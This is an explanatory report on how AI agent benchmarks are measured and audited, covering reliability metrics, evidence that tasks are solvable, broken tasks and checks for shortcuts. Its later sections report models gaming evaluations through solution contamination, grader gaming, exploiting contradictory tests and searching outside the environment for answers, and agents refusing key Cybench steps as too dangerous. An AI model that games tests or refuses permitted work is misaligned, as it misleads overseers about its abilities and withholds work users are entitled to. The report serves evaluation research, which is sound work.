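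The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker can try again, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, better reflects the risk. If Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones is 30% and attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. But AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real attacker might not get five attempts. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should care more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

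Choosing between a pass/fail score and an average score can change which model ranks first. On Claw-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three runs on 70.4% of tasks, the highest share of any model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score (81.4%). When Ye and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random, the share of tasks passed in at least one of three runs (pass@3) hardly changed, but the share passed in all three (pass^3) fell by up to 24 points.

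#### The Princeton work on reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), to which the International Network refers its readers, measures consistency separately from success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA, which tests general assistants, and a corrected set of 26 τ-bench tasks. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p̂*−1)². This is 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails, and 0.36 for one that passes four times in five. Because an agent that fails everything is perfectly consistent, the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. With only five runs, it also somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would average 0.2 rather than 0.

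Consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability by combining consistency with robustness, such as coping with rephrased instructions, and with how well agents predict their own success. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

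Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a company can avoid assigning it those tasks, but it can't do that if the failures change from run to run. The comment also asks that nobody present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

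#### More runs or more tasks?

With repeated runs, the suitability of the simple standard error formula depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives valid intervals for the wider population but intervals that are too wide for the fixed set.

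Suppose, based on METR's description of GPT-5, that an agent always solves a third of a benchmark's 100 tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time.

| Standard error of the pass rate | One run per task | Six runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| For these 100 tasks only | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| For similar tasks in general | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |

Six runs of 100 tasks are not 600 independent samples. An evaluator who put *n* = 600 into the formula would get 2.0 points, less than half the correct figure for similar tasks in general. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the correct figure only to 4.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark contains. Reducing it further requires more tasks. Extra runs are still the only way to find out which tasks the agent solves every time.

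Inspect Evals tells builders to keep any score that needs averaging, including a partial score, in the main score field, which can hold several values. By default, the Inspect software averages each sample's main score over its runs before averaging over samples, but it doesn't do this for numbers stored as metadata.

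## What counts as evidence that a task can be solved?

An agent that fails a task on every run may lack the skill, or the task may be impossible. Further failed runs don't show which is true. To rule out that the task is impossible, someone has to complete it or at least show how an agent could.

The UK minimum is low. Black and colleagues require a log showing that a frontier model or a person can complete "at least a single sample". If the evaluation has distinct categories, the contributor "should" supply one for each. This sentence is in the required part of the standard, so it is probably a requirement despite the word "should". But contributors choose the categories themselves, and the standard defines a category only as a "natural grouping".

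### What one completed sample proves

One completed sample is good evidence against faults that would block every sample, such as a sandbox that doesn't start or an agent that has no way to submit an answer. The other samples could still have faults of their own, such as a missing file or a wrong stored answer.

Let *u* be the share of samples that are unsolvable. If a builder picks *k* samples at random from a large evaluation, the chance that all of them are solvable is (1−*u*)^*k*. If testers complete all *k*, the builder can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *u* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value is:

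upper bound on *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Random samples completed | Share that could still be unsolvable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In an evaluation of 200 samples, completing one random sample shows with 95% confidence that at most 190 are impossible, and completing 30 lowers that limit to 17. Completing 59 is enough to lower it to 5% of the samples, but takes 118 hours of skilled work if each task takes two hours.

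One log per category lowers the bound for the whole evaluation but barely lowers it for each category. With ten categories of equal size and one random log from each, the bound is 26% for the whole evaluation, the same as for any ten random samples, but still 95% for a single category. The logs do rule out a category in which no sample can be solved, for instance because every sample needs a tool that the agent doesn't have.

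These bounds hold only for samples picked at random, but the UK standard lets contributors choose their own. Contributors must also run the evaluation on a frontier model, so the easiest way to get a log is to keep one of that model's passes. Such a log shows that at least one sample is solvable, probably one of the easiest, but is no evidence about the rest. The pass may also not be genuine, since an agent that returns nothing could produce a passing log on τ-bench's airline tasks. The required check of the trial run's logs covers technical failures but not false accepts.

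Random sampling also works badly when the tasks are very hard. Suppose testers complete 24 of 30 random samples and give up on six. Those six may be impossible or just difficult. If the builder has to allow for all six being impossible, the upper bound on the share of impossible tasks is about 36%, compared with about 10% if testers had completed all 30.

### A skilled person who did not write the task

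METR's bounty rules required more, including a separate quality-assurance run for most tasks. The tester was not allowed to know anything about the task beyond the prompt. METR wanted someone fairly skilled in the field, which for a programming task meant at least a few years' experience. The task author had to note any large difference between the tester's setup and the agent's. The tester logged their progress with timestamps about every half hour and answered a set of review questions at the end.

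This evidence is valuable because a tester who doesn't already know the task gets stuck if the prompt leaves out something they need. An author trying out their own task may not notice the omission, because they already know which file matters and what the scorer expects.

METR's rule called for a documented attempt but did not say that the tester had to succeed. It also did not establish whether an agent would have enough time. Testers paused the timer during breaks and while a long program was running, which makes sense for measuring human effort, but an agent's time limit may keep running. Inspect Evals recommends checking more directly by having a capable model attempt the task and measuring how many turns, tokens and seconds it needs.

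The two exceptions weaken the evidence in different ways. For a task with a track record, METR accepted the history as evidence that the design was sound, but the author still had to confirm that the version in the sandbox worked. For a task too long to test in full, METR accepted an expedited run. The tester read the instructions, explored the sandbox, noted anything confusing or missing, and described how they would approach the problem. The author could then supply hints or partial solutions, as long as this was noted in the record.

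An expedited run can reveal a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. But if hints get the tester past every hard step, the run does not show that a person could find those steps unaided. Expedited runs therefore give the weakest evidence for the longest tasks, which evaluators often need to test the strongest models.

### Reference solutions

A reference solution takes few resources to run, so a builder can provide one for every sample. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* lists a solution file among the parts of each task. In Terminal-Bench's tutorial example, the agent has to create a pair of login keys, and the solution is a one-command script. An oracle agent, Terminal-Bench's version of a gold solver, runs the script in the task's sandbox. A pass shows that the task can be solved in the sandbox and that the scorer accepts at least one solution.

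Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write such tasks, pairs this with a second run in which the agent does nothing. The reference solution must pass and the empty run must fail. The empty run would have exposed τ-bench's problem with forbidden requests, but builders can't simply apply the rule to tasks where doing nothing is correct. Harbor, a later framework for running agent tasks, makes the solution file optional, though its documentation warns that the oracle check isn't available without one.

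The Agentic Benchmark Checklist treats evidence of solvability and a reference solution as separate items. Item T.8 is about whether the builder has verified that each task is solvable, and T.9 is about whether an automatic solver can complete them all. Zhu and colleagues gave these verdicts on seven of the benchmarks they assessed:

| Benchmark | Verified as solvable (T.8) | Reference solution (T.9) | Basis for the verdicts |
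|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | Each problem has a real developer's fix |
| MLE-bench | Yes | Yes | People entered the original competitions |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Yes | Yes | The builders verified the tasks and supplied a solver |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Human experts checked the tasks |
| GAIA | Yes | No | The builders included a verification step |
| WebArena | No | No | Nobody fully checked the tasks for ambiguity |
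| BIRD (database queries) | No | No | Nobody fully checked the questions for ambiguity |

OSWorld shows why T.9 is useful even when people have already checked the tasks. Its tasks were solvable when experts checked them, but 13 of the 46 browser tasks later broke because the websites they relied on changed. A benchmark builder can rerun a script every month to find broken tasks, while repeating a human check that often would cost far more.

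SWE-bench Verified earned both points because a developer had fixed each problem. The developer's fix proves that a solution exists, but not that the agent has enough information to find it. The fix also passes tests that are unfair to agents, such as one that requires the name `get_annotation`, which the task doesn't mention.

#### When the script knows too much

Reviewers of new tasks see this fault often enough to check for it. Bercovich (2026) gives an example in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, which draws on his work as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench. The task is to clean up invoices that contain typing errors. The task's author wrote a script that corrects them using a particular measure of word similarity, and it works because the author also chose the errors. The same method would have failed on slightly different errors, and the instructions don't specify which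 method to use.

Bercovich wants a reference solution to solve the problem as an agent would, first running commands that reveal what is wrong and then applying a fix. If the script goes straight to the answer, the reviewer should suspect that it relies on information the agent can't get. This is a useful test, but it depends on the reviewer's judgement, and an author can add exploratory commands to a finished script that never needed them.

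A reference solution can't show that the scorer is fair to other approaches either. Bercovich has seen tests tied so closely to the author's solution that any other correct approach would fail. One task required setting up a computer so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests ran the operations as different users, while another inspected the permission settings directly. The author's script passed both, but a different arrangement of settings might have met the goal and failed the second group. A reviewer can look for such cases by turning a failed agent's log into an alternative script and stepping through it.

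A script also uses time differently from an agent. Bercovich built a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the time limit was two hours. A correct script installs it once, but an agent that makes a mistake in the setup may need a second or third installation. A script that finishes in time therefore doesn't show that two hours is enough to work out the solution.

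Some correct solutions don't give the same result each time. Bercovich ran his own solution to a language-modelling task 25 times. In one check, the expected word's position in a ranked list varied from 1st to 40th. If the scorer had required a place in the top ten, a single run of the reference solution could have passed or failed by luck. By the same bound that applies to random samples, a reference solution that passes 25 runs out of 25 could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%.

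A builder could combine reference solutions with human runs, since each can reveal problems that the other misses. Scripted reference solutions can cover all 200 samples and show that the sandbox and scorer work. Skilled newcomers can then attempt a random 30 samples using only the prompt. If they complete all 30, the builder can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the samples require knowledge that a skilled newcomer lacks.

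### Checking the path without solving the task

A reviewer can also look for evidence without completing the task. In its validity review, Inspect Evals tells reviewers to trace the path from the prompt to success, listing what the agent would have to do at each step and checking that it has the tools, files and services to do it. Reviewers don't need to be able to solve the task themselves, because "models are broadly capable".

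This kind of review can find a task that requires the agent to send an email but provides no email tool. It would also have found the OSWorld task about battery data on a machine with no battery. It is worse at finding a step that looks possible but doesn't work, such as a server that starts and then rejects every login, because that kind of failure appears only when someone runs the task.

Inspect Evals also has reviewers check whether an agent could *fail* each sample. Suppose a security test asks a model to reveal a password, but the sandbox contains no password. A model that tries to comply can only invent one, so the test can't distinguish a real leak from a made-up one. Similarly, a model that has no way to send Bitcoin will always pass a test of whether it refrains from sending any. Running a reference solution wouldn't reveal either fault, because it would pass both tests.

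#### Pipelines in which agents do the checking

In *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes tasks involving email, calendars, files and other everyday applications, and another reviews them. The reviewing agent rebuilds each environment twice and compares the results, checks that a program can score the task objectively, and judges whether the task is difficult enough. It gives each task a total score out of 100, and those above 80 go to three human annotators. Tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair and cost about $35 to $40 each to build.

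The reviewing agent does not solve the task. The human annotators' review covers the instructions, the reference answer and the scoring rubric, but doesn't include completing the task. Liang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the environments are reproducible but much weaker evidence that the tasks are solvable. Their later tests of 11 models don't provide the missing evidence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 60 out of 100 on 80% of the 40 tasks, but a model can score 60 without finishing the required work.

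*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes attempts at a solution, but its pipeline gives priority to tasks on which those attempts fail. An agent writes a scientific question, prepares the data files and computes the answer. The same model then tries the question three times without seeing the answer. If every valid attempt fails, the task counts as hard. The same model also judges whether the question and data support a single correct answer. The pipeline revises any task that is not both hard and verifiable, for up to ten rounds, and keeps one version, giving priority to harder ones.

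Zhu and colleagues treat consistent failure on easy tasks as a possible sign that the tasks are impossible (item T.10 of their checklist). In *AutoSciBench*, consistent failure is the goal, and only the judge separates a hard task from a broken one. In one example, the solver has to count molecules in sequencing data, where each molecule carries a short genetic barcode. The first version had clean barcodes, but the revision added errors to some of them, and the solver then counted damaged barcodes as extra molecules in all three attempts. That is a realistic mistake, and methods for correcting barcode errors exist. But an agent that adds the errors itself can know the true count without working it out from the damaged data, so its answer can be right even if the data no longer determine it.

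Results from newer models provided better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy was 94.0% on the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol had written. A model's average accuracy can't exceed the share of tasks it solves at least once, so probably no more than 6% of these tasks are impossible. This assumes that few of the answers that matched the reference answers were lucky guesses or mistakes that the two OpenAI models shared. On the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 had written, Claude Opus 5 averaged 81.8%. The remaining 18% could reflect hard tasks, ambiguous tasks or wrong reference answers, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between them.

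### Hard for models but possible for people

Black and colleagues recommend evaluations that are challenging for current models "but theoretically possible", and hard enough that models won't reach the top scores for 12 to 24 months. These aims conflict in practice because the most direct proof that an agent can do a task is that one has done it, and a task that agents can already do may not stay challenging for long. The UK minimum accepts a log from a person, so the proof doesn't have to come from an agent.

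The ARC Prize Foundation took this approach much further with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small game-like environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the Foundation kept an environment only if at least two, working independently, finished every level the first time they saw it. If fewer than two succeeded, the designers looked at where players had given up, watched recordings of their games and revised the environment. Every environment therefore has its own evidence that it can be solved, so no sampling bound is necessary.

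When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. People had finished every environment, so the low scores could not be due to impossible games. They could still have been due to the interface, since a model receives the screen as data and sends its moves through software. The Foundation had some evidence against this from harnesses it hired researchers to build around three of the public environments, which it then tried on the others. In one of those others, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, so the interface can't have been the obstacle there. In another, it scored 0.0% with and without a harness. For the 25 public environments, the Foundation also released a program that replays human moves and scores 100%, which is in effect a reference solution.

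The Foundation also checked that the environments were not too easy to pass by luck. It set a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts for a player pressing buttons at random, but allowed a higher rate on the deliberately easy opening levels.

Human success shows that a task is possible, but not how long models will take to solve it. *ARC-AGI-3* was clearly solvable, but it stayed hard for less than 12 months. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Bercovich points out that models and people find different tasks difficult. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, and then get stuck in a text editor that any programmer can use.

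Black and colleagues suggest evaluations with adjustable difficulty, which would ease the conflict. A builder could confirm that the easier settings are solvable with completed runs, then raise the difficulty as models improve. Those runs are evidence about the harder settings only if the harder settings preserve whatever made the easier ones solvable. Adding more computers to a simulated network, for example, might accidentally cut off the route to the target.

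Using ten testers per task is also practical only for short tasks. Most *ARC-AGI-3* environments take a few minutes. For a task that takes an expert a week, ten testers would need ten weeks of expert work in total, and the experts might be hard to find.

### A network with no planted way in

Builders of hacking tests usually plant a weakness in the target and know how to exploit it. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, advises in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* that an evaluation should have a known, well-defined solution. Ideally, the builder is also confident that no easier solution exists. The known solution shows that the test can be solved and, if there is no easier one, sets a minimum for its difficulty.

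According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, had been through a security design review and had no intentionally planted route in. AISI wanted to find out whether models could discover one themselves. This makes the test more realistic, since real companies don't plant weaknesses for attackers to find, but it also removes the usual guarantee that a route exists.

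EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The network was therefore solvable in the form these models were given. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have left this open, since either a weak model or a network that nobody could break into would explain them.

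Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on AISI's network. Its runs therefore prove only that the network could be broken into with that head start, and there is still no such proof for the network as AISI designed it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures now count as evidence of lower ability if it had the same head start, but they remain ambiguous if it didn't.

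*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". Without a known solution, AISI had little basis for estimating the difficulty, which is the second problem that Irregular's advice is meant to prevent.

A test can be worth running even if nobody has shown that it can be solved. If the aim is to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a failure is informative even if no route in exists, because the network was safe from that model. As a measure of the model's skill, the same failure means little until somebody has broken in.

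### Problems that nobody has solved

Open research problems are the clearest example of tasks that can be scored but have no reference solution to show that they can be solved. A computer could check a mathematical proof that nobody has found yet, or confirm that a new algorithm takes fewer steps than the best one known.

Under the UK minimum, a contributor can't supply a log for an unsolved problem, because a completed log would mean that someone had solved it. The contributor could still meet the requirement by putting solved and unsolved problems in one category and submitting a log of a solved one. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to covering unsolved problems, with items on quality measures for tasks where a perfect answer is out of reach. For MLE-bench, Zhu and colleagues accepted past competition entries as reference solutions, which show that an agent can reach a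 certain level but not that it can exceed it.

Solving an open problem is unusually convincing evidence of a model's ability, since it proves that the task was solvable and there was no published answer for the model to have memorised. Failure is weak evidence of inability because the task may have been impossible. The mathematical statement may be false, or the best known algorithm may already be the best possible. Open problems are therefore useful for showing that a model has an ability, but poorly suited to a safety case that depends on showing that it doesn't.

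Builders can remove some of the ambiguity by changing the task. If they ask for either a proof or a disproof, the task no longer depends on the statement being true, although some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. If they score the size of an improvement, they can test the scorer on the best known result, which it should accept as valid and record as an improvement of zero. They can also test it on solved problems of the same kind, where it should accept a published proof and reject the same proof with a step missing.

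Irregular's own FrontierCyber tests may include tasks without a known solution. The models look for zero-days, flaws that the makers don't yet know about, in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved no Elite challenges either. Unless Irregular has a working solution to each Elite challenge, those zeros could reflect impossible tasks as well as the models' limits. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on Hard than on Medium may be due to chance, or the difficulty ratings may have been partly guesswork.

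An evaluator who includes tasks without solvability evidence can report them separately. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have such evidence, and an agent passes 45 of these and none of the other 40. The agent's success rate on solvable tasks is 45% if all 40 are solvable and 75% if none are. A developer who has promised extra safeguards at 55% would have to add them in the second case but not in the first.

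## How often are tasks impossible or passable without being solved, and how is this found?

The share of faulty tasks differs widely between benchmarks. Broken tasks accounted for 4.7% of failures in the audit of 150 failed runs, but auditors judged half of τ-bench's airline tasks faulty. Tasks that are impossible by accident make agents look worse than they are. Builders also include impossible tasks deliberately, to test whether an agent declines a request it shouldn't carry out. These can make agents look better than they are, since an agent that does nothing may pass.

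### Tasks that are impossible by accident

Website changes broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks because many of the scorers look for a named element in a page's code. After a redesign, an agent can fail even when it does what the prompt says. Zhu and colleagues report that the changes lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points on the browser tasks. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure is right only if the agent would have passed all 13 tasks had they still worked. If it would have passed half, the loss was about 14 points.

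Command-line tasks depend on outside resources too. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench, of which 12 (43%) relied on a software package, web page or online service that had changed since the benchmark's release. Cheaper models used as reviewers agreed poorly about which tasks had this fault, so Buchanan and colleagues found it by rerunning the reference solutions.

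A reference solution can also fail because of the evaluator's setup. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in their own environment. The solution failed on 22 tasks, ten tasks produced no verdict, and one task's environment didn't build, so they excluded all 33. Many of these tasks presumably work in their original environments, but an evaluator who skipped this check would have counted the failures against the agents.

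Other tasks were unfair from the start. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update of a 2024 benchmark of office work, lists several. One kind of task required the agent to assign work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks, but its search tool returned at most five results. The answer key to a question about who had the fewest overdue tasks left out everyone who had none. Ten prompts displayed the line breaks in an email as code, and the scorer failed agents that copied the text exactly.

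### Half of τ-bench's airline tasks

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one and, for some tasks, checks that the agent's replies contain certain text.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a seat-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

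Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the share of tasks passed on all five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents had consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. The rise is partly due to how the researchers searched. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which better agents did relatively worse, and removing such tasks is bound to raise scores. They may also have missed faulty tasks that agents tend to pass.

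Amazon researchers had already audited the same tasks for *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon audit flagged 24 tasks. Both audits flagged 20, and at least one flagged 29, so about 40% to 58% of the tasks are faulty, depending on whether one counts only the tasks flagged by both audits or all those flagged by either.

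#### Requests that the agent should refuse

The airline set also contains deliberately impossible tasks, the forbidden requests that let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of the set. The same agent passes 6% of the retail tasks. Because it gets the same result every time, it also scores 38% on the airline tasks under pass^5, a measure meant to reward reliability. The 13 agents, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average pass^5 of 20.8%.

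A second flaw affects 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, where the scorer looks for text that comes straight from the database and accepts it anywhere in a reply. An agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks. It also passes the forbidden requests, for a total of 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

Forbidden requests are still worth testing. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break it roughly four times as often. A better scorer could check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the change wasn't allowed. The builder could also pair each forbidden request with a similar permitted one, which an agent that never acts would fail.

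Benchmark builders also use impossible tasks to measure cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, in which the instructions and the tests contradict each other. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass shows that an agent exploited the tests.

#### Corrected versions

There are now several versions of the airline tasks. Sierra, which developed τ-bench, audited the simulated customers for its successor, τ²-bench, and found that some ended conversations too early or lacked necessary constraints. For the later τ³-bench, Sierra corrected the older tasks, often in response to outside audits such as Amazon's. Princeton University's leaderboard page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* instead describes a set of 26 tasks that leaves out the 24 with known faults. Scores from different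 versions aren't comparable, so a report of a τ-bench score should name the version.

Even after answer keys are corrected, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found 24, all of them airline tasks, in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. If only the database is checked, an agent that never responds passes these tasks just as an agent that carefully refuses the request does.

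### How common are shortcuts?

SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, is the most extreme case. Zhu and colleagues found that its builders had not isolated the tests from the agent, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. This finding doesn't show that any published score was false.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a much broader search, covering 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Three models had instructions to pass each task without solving it, and at least one succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model separated the shortcuts from genuine solutions, and people who checked the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms. The true share may be higher, since the three models couldn't see the scorers' code and may have missed some weaknesses. But the 22% doesn't estimate how much scores are inflated,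 because agents with ordinary instructions won't take every shortcut.

#### What agents did in ordinary runs

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its stored transcripts with a language model, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating it reported. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the builder implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

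On the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, GPT-5 passed three times through solution contamination and o3 once. These four cases made up 0.3% of the logs, and the other nine models had none. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once; o3 passed two tasks through solution contamination (0.1% of the logs), and o4-mini passed five through grader gaming (0.2%). The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where several models found the same loopholes.

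These rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts to pass without solving the task were also far more common than successful ones. In one Cybench analysis, for example, all 14 models tried at least once to guess an answer, and none guessed correctly. With weaker scorers, some of these attempts would have passed.

Luo and colleagues found much higher rates in newer models. They reviewed 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks and labelled a pass "unearned" if it didn't reflect a real solution to the intended task. An unearned pass counted as a violation only if the transcript showed a specific means of exploitation, a deliberate choice to use it and a link to the grade. These are the results on SWE-bench Pro:

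| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The table's percentages can't be compared directly with CAISI's, because CAISI's are shares of all runs and the table's are shares of the tasks that the models passed. A task counts if any passing attempt contains a violation. The models also had different access to the internet and to stored solutions, which may explain part of the drop in percentages for the newest models.

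The fall in the violation rate could also be misleading because a model that stops exploiting a task may then fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. Luo and colleagues checked this for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67%, so most of the fall remains.

Models can also look for shortcuts outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had sought benchmark solutions there while being evaluated, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

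Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating clear rules in the prompt. Rules alone probably won't reduce shortcuts much. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Stated rules still help a reviewer decide whether a pass should count.

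### Checks on the task and the results

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing and examine every task it passes. Under item R.13 of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, builders should report the score of a trivial agent like this one. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA did so, with a search engine as its trivial agent. On WebArena, a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of the tasks. Reassuringly, the do-nothing agent that Zhang and colleagues ran failed all 72 of the command-line tasks they could use.

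A scorer that fails an empty submission may still accept a poor one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran reference solutions after removing the last quarter, or just the last line that had any effect. A random agent is useful where there are few possible answers or moves, because it shows how often luck is enough to pass. Models told to look for shortcuts are a more demanding test than any of these, but they cost more to run and someone has to confirm what they find.

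#### Surprising results

Item T.10 of the checklist treats repeated failure on easy tasks as a warning sign, along with success only on hard tasks, which may indicate a shortcut. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds other warning signs, such as a pass in suspiciously few steps or a run that stopped close to its limit.

This method requires a rough idea of how hard each task is. It also can't reveal a shortcut on a task the agent would probably have solved anyway, because a pass would surprise nobody. And reviewers may not look closely enough. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench points for both T.10 and verified solvability (T.8), although a do-nothing agent passed more than a third of the airline tasks and later audits judged about half of them faulty.

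#### Isolation and clean-up

Under item T.4, builders should clear all data left by one run before the next begins. BIRD, the benchmark of database queries, failed this item because its database was neither read-only nor reset between runs. One agent's mistake could therefore make a later task impossible or change its correct answer. Under T.5, builders must keep agents from accessing the correct answers, and SWE-Lancer and KernelBench both failed this requirement.

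A benchmark can meet T.5 and still leak answers in use. Zhu and colleagues judged that SWE-bench Verified met T.5 because agents couldn't reach the answers. CAISI, however, gave agents internet access so that they could install software, and o3 then passed two tasks through solution contamination. Evaluators therefore need to check that agents are isolated from the answers in the configuration they run.

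Repaired tasks also need to be tested with fresh runs. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task in which a patch blocked the known route to protected material but left a readable copy elsewhere. Replaying the old transcript suggested that the patch had fixed the problem, but in fresh runs one attempt in seven found the copy. After the copy was removed, two models made four attempts in total. One passed legitimately, and none accessed the protected material.

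### Reading transcripts

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, advise reading some transcripts before building any automatic scanner. For large collections, they suggest sampling from both passes and fails, from tasks with mixed results and from unusually short or long runs. In their example, agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, and transcripts showed that some had declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways, so the researchers had a language model sort the runs into four groups, from no refusal to a complete failure to attempt the task.

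Such refusals make a fail harder to interpret. They hide the model's ability in a test of what it can do, but they are part of the result in a test of how a product will behave for its users.

A language model can read every transcript, which people rarely have time to do. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, a model helped review 1,300 runs and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score near 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass. This separates runs in which the agent only tried something suspicious from those whose result is in doubt.

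Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI agents that help maintain the collection, describes five standard scanners. One summarises why the agent succeeded or failed. The other four look for reasons to doubt the verdict:

| Scanner | What it flags | Verdict in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| External failure | Network faults, missing software, blocks against bots | Fail |
| Formatting failure | A correct answer in the wrong format | Fail |
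| Ethical refusal | A refusal on ethical or safety grounds | Fail |
| Reward hacking success | A pass by unintended means | Pass |

A user who adds a scanner specifies whether its flag invalidates a success, a failure, both or neither. According to Inspect Evals, scanning is faster than manual review but may miss subtle problems.

#### Checking the scanners

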